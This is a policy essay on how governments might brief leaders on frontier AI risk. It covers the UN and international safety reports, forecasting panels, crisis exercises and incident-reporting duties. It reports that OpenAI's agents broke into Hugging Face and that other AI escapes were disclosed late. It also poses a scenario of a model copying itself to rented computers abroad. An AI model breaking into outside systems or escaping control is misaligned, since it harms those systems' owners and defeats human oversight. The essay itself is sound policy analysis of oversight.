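The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published assessments of how AI will change hacking. When the Commons Treasury Committee wrote to it about frontier AI on 25 June 2026, it replied fairly quickly, in three weeks, but the committee published both letters only in September (the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026); National Cyber Security Centre (2026)).

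Intelligence agencies are used to studying people who hide their plans, so they are well suited to assessing misuse of AI. They are less suited to assessing loss of control, because most of the evidence is in the AI companies' computers and the agencies have no particular expertise in how models behave. Still, a National Intelligence Estimate on the subject would at least show Trump where the agencies disagreed. Clayton, who oversees those estimates, could commission one.

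### The Politburo's study sessions

China's Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, meets several times a year for a collective study session, where a specialist usually lectures and Xi Jinping then speaks. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did so in April 2025. At the 2025 session, Xi described both AI's risks and its opportunities as unprecedented, and called for early warning and emergency response.

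Britain and the United States have no equivalent of these study sessions. A session ensures that the whole leadership hears the same lecture, from a scientist rather than someone selling AI. But the party chooses the lecturer, and hearing from only one expert is a poor way to learn about a dispute between experts. The official accounts focus on Xi's conclusions, so outsiders don't know whether Gao or Zheng discussed the risk of human extinction or the wide range of estimates of that risk.

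The sessions also came after important decisions. China adopted its national AI plan in 2017 and began a national programme of data-centre hubs in 2022. What the Politburo has heard matters to other governments too, because the best argument for building without conditions is that China would build anyway. Chinese leaders have a reason to agree to limits if they understand the risk of losing control of AI and take it seriously, but if they have heard only about jobs and disinformation, foreign negotiators would have to explain the danger first.

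### Hearings and technology assessment

A legislature can hear from critics whom a government would rather not meet. Its members choose the witnesses, who answer in public and can contradict one another. Members can also use hearings to respond quickly to events. Obernolte questioned Kratsios about the centre's funding the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and used the breach as his main example of why the centre mattered.

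A legislative hearing mostly informs the people who attend, and a prime minister rarely does. Five minutes of questions from each member is also a poor way to learn how an AI model works. The British government normally replies to a select committee's report within two months, so it can announce a project before it responds.

Some legislatures employ their own analysts. The British Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes short notes, many about four pages long, that outside experts review before publication. The American Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and which began work in 1974, produced long studies that set out policy options without recommending one. A board of 12 legislators, half from each party, oversaw it. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, partly because members thought its studies took too long. The Government Accountability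 Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, now does some of the same work.

Those studies show why it is hard to give leaders advice on AI that is both timely and thorough. A careful two-year assessment that began when Britain published its build-out plan would be finished in January 2027, after dozens of permits and several generations of models. A four-page note can be written in time, but it has little room to explain why one researcher puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 20%.

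### The International AI Safety Report

Thirty countries agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to support an independent scientific report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned it, and AISI provides the secretariat. Kyle sent the first full edition to Parliament on 29 January 2025 and described it as the work of 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio (Kyle, 2025). Representatives of the 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advised the experts.

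The International AI Safety Report covers what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. National representatives and outside reviewers comment on drafts, but Yoshua Bengio, the chair, and the writers decide what goes in. Governments have more control over the reports of the UN's climate panel, where their delegates approve the summary line by line. That is slow, but a government can't easily disown a sentence it has approved. Bengio's team can write faster and more bluntly, though governments have less reason to feel bound by the result.

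The 2025 edition was fairly open about disagreement. It reported broad agreement that the AI of the time could not escape human control, then described three views of the next several years: that loss of control was implausible, that it was likely, and that it had a modest probability but was severe enough to deserve attention. These views cover most of the range of expert opinion, including the sceptical part, but the passage omits how many experts hold each one and what evidence would change their minds. A prime minister could finish it believing that the three groups were the same size, or that the modest-probability view was a compromise everybody could accept.

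The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. This gives a leader who dislikes regulation less reason to dismiss it as campaigning, but anyone deciding on a data centre has to work out what it implies. Kyle's covering letter began with the government's "bold new AI blueprint", published 16 days earlier. Although the full report came out after the blueprint, officials drafting the blueprint could have used the interim report that Bengio's team released in May 2024.

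AI also advances faster than the report is updated. Work on the 2025 edition ended in early December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them. His team has since published shorter updates between the annual editions. The second edition appeared in February 2026, when Britain was already choosing sites for its growth zones.

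### The UN's scientific panel

The UN has a newer body with wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and serve three-year terms, independently of governments and companies. The secretary-general proposed them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 despite American opposition. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

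The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, and the UN sent it to all 193 member states before a meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Ressa told reporters that "the pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The report covered much more than catastrophe, including jobs, children's safety, and translation software that makes errors in medical diagnoses. It also found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Those countries probably gain the most from the panel, because their leaders have no AISI to consult.

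Ressa said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. That makes the report hard to dismiss, but experts have no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is, so the rule excludes much of what a leader needs to know about the risk. For example, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported Bengio's comment in the press release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A researcher who puts the risk at 0.01% and one who puts it at 50% could both agree with that, so a leader cannot learn from it how likely experts think a catastrophe is.

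The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also recognizes that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Three weeks after the panel published its *Preliminary Report*, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to the *Preliminary Report*, the panel's next annual report is for a meeting in New York in May 2027, but the panel also plans briefs on fast-moving issues. A ten-page brief on the summer's incidents, published that autumn, might have been more useful to leaders than another general report.

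Ressa called the report "the moment the world stops being able to say it didn't know". That is true of governments, which received it, but much less certain for their leaders, because a document sent to a foreign ministry may never reach the president. A leader who reads both international reports should also know that Bengio leads both projects. He is widely respected, and dozens of other scientists share the work, but agreement between the reports is not independent confirmation.

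### A risk assessment before public support

Better reports won't help much if leaders can make their decisions without them. Governments could make expert advice a required step, for instance by refusing to give an AI infrastructure project land, money or priority for electricity until they had published an assessment of its effect on catastrophic risk. The assessment would cover how much compute the project would add, who could use it to train frontier AI, what tests those developers accept and how far expert estimates differ. It would also include a judgment on whether developers would otherwise build the same systems elsewhere.

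The most serious objection is delay. A country that spends a year on an assessment may lose the investment to one that doesn't, and opponents of a data centre could go to court over any weakness in the document, as they do with environmental assessments. A single assessment for the whole programme, updated yearly, would avoid most of this delay, and officials could write it while sites wait for grid connections. Parliament could also require ministers to publish the assessment and answer questions about it, but prevent anyone from using it to challenge a permit in court. This would weaken the duty, but it would also keep opponents from using it to obstruct construction generally.

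Capture is harder to prevent. If the department that wants the data centres writes the assessment, its officials will be under pressure to find that the risk is small. AISI could write it instead, but it depends on the goodwill of the developers it would be assessing. Publishing the assessment would help somewhat, since outsiders found the hundredfold error in Britain's emissions estimate only because the department had published its figures.

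### Recorded minority opinions

A committee that has to agree on one text tends to remove whatever its members dispute. It could instead let any member add a short, reasoned dissent. The Bank of England does something similar with interest rates. It publishes how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee voted and why, so a chancellor can tell a 9–0 decision from a 5–4 one.

The senior civil servant in each British government department must put an objection on record if a spending proposal is unlawful, improper, unworkable or poor value. The minister can then go ahead only by giving a written direction, which the government normally publishes. AISI's director could have a similar right to object to public support for frontier AI projects. A minister could still overrule the director, but would have to sign a statement saying so. That statement would be far better evidence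 that the minister had been told of the risk than anything now available for Britain's growth zones.

Recording dissent risks false balance. Tobacco companies prolonged doubt about smoking for decades by promoting a few friendly scientists, and a leader who wants to ignore a warning can usually find a dissenter to cite. Briefings can reduce this risk by reporting how many experts hold each view and what they know about the subject. In the AI Impacts survey, about a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. Both groups are large enough that omitting either would misrepresent expert opinion more than including both.

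### Structured forecasts

Officials could ask a standing panel of experts for probabilities before each major decision. Its members would answer privately, read one another's reasons and answer again, and the leader would see the full spread of answers. The most useful questions would compare the risk with and without a policy. For example, officials might ask how likely an AI agent is to attack an outside organisation in the coming year if the government requires independent tests, and how likely if it doesn't. If typical answers were 25% and 40%, the leader could weigh a 15-percentage-point reduction in risk against the cost of the tests.

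Forecasters would need to track their accuracy. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If an event occurs, a 90% forecast scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and a 30% forecast scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and over dozens of questions they show whose estimates deserve more weight. But forecasters can only score the forecast for the policy the government adopted, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other policy.

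Forecasts also work badly for the catastrophe itself, because nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction. In the worked example, safety conditions lowered the risk from 10% to 9.9%, and no panel can reliably detect a difference that small. The panel would have to forecast earlier signs instead, such as AI systems escaping during tests or the share of AI research that runs without supervision, and a leader would still need an argument connecting those signs to disaster.

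A deeper objection is that experts with numbers might take over decisions that belong to elected politicians. A prime minister who goes against a panel's 10% estimate of catastrophe would look reckless, even with good reasons. But the panel would estimate only how likely different outcomes are. The briefing should leave politicians to decide how much risk the public should accept in return for better hospitals or a stronger position against China. A leader is also more likely to hand that decision to a single trusted adviser than to 20 forecasters who visibly disagree.

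### Crisis exercises for leaders

An exercise would make a leader apply terms that a briefing can leave them able to repeat but barely understand. Officials might say that a developer has reported that a model has copied itself to rented computers in three countries, and that one of those computers is in a British growth zone, in a building that hospitals also use. The prime minister would then have to find out who can order a shutdown, how long it takes and whether the copies abroad make it pointless.

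An exercise like this would be most valuable before the government approves a site. If it showed that nobody had the power to isolate part of a data centre, ministers could write that power into the terms of support while the operator was still seeking their approval. It would also test a leader's understanding better than a speech does, because a president who believes that a "little gear" will stop any dangerous system would have to identify the actual mechanism.

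But whoever writes the scenario can steer the leader, and if the AI always escapes, the exercise becomes a form of lobbying. Officials should vary the story, let sceptics help write it, and include a false alarm in which an unnecessary shutdown harms patients and businesses. Governments also seldom reveal what went wrong in these exercises. Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016 but did not publish the report until 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Details that would help an attacker should stay secret, but a government could tell Parliament within a few months which powers it found it lacked and when it would fix the gaps.

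### A duty to report incidents

Leaders can't receive good advice about failures that companies haven't disclosed. After the Hugging Face breach, AI companies revealed a series of other escapes, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In a September letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These reports may still never reach a president, let alone a British prime minister.

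Clayton's task force agreed in October to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems, though it didn't discuss new laws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. In November it discussed national standards for reporting and how to encourage banks, energy companies and other essential services to report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. A law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

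That fear of legal consequences is also the best argument against a strict duty to report. A developer that expects every report to lead to a lawsuit or a headline may look less hard for incidents, or decide that an escape was only a test. Public reports could also teach attackers how an escape worked. Aviation addresses much of this by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to a body that doesn't punish them, and by giving them some protection from penalties if they report promptly. AI developers could similarly send full reports to AISI or CAISI and publish a summary. The penalty for hiding an incident would have to be much larger than any harm the developer would suffer from reporting it.

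Most AI incidents happen inside a few companies, so even a confidential reporting system would depend heavily on their honesty. Whistleblower protection and occasional inspections of activity logs would make concealment riskier. Governments could also require the responsible minister to read a list of a developer's incidents before it received another grid connection or allocation of public land. The list would cover incidents since the last such connection or allocation and include AISI's opinion on whether the developer had fixed the cause of each.
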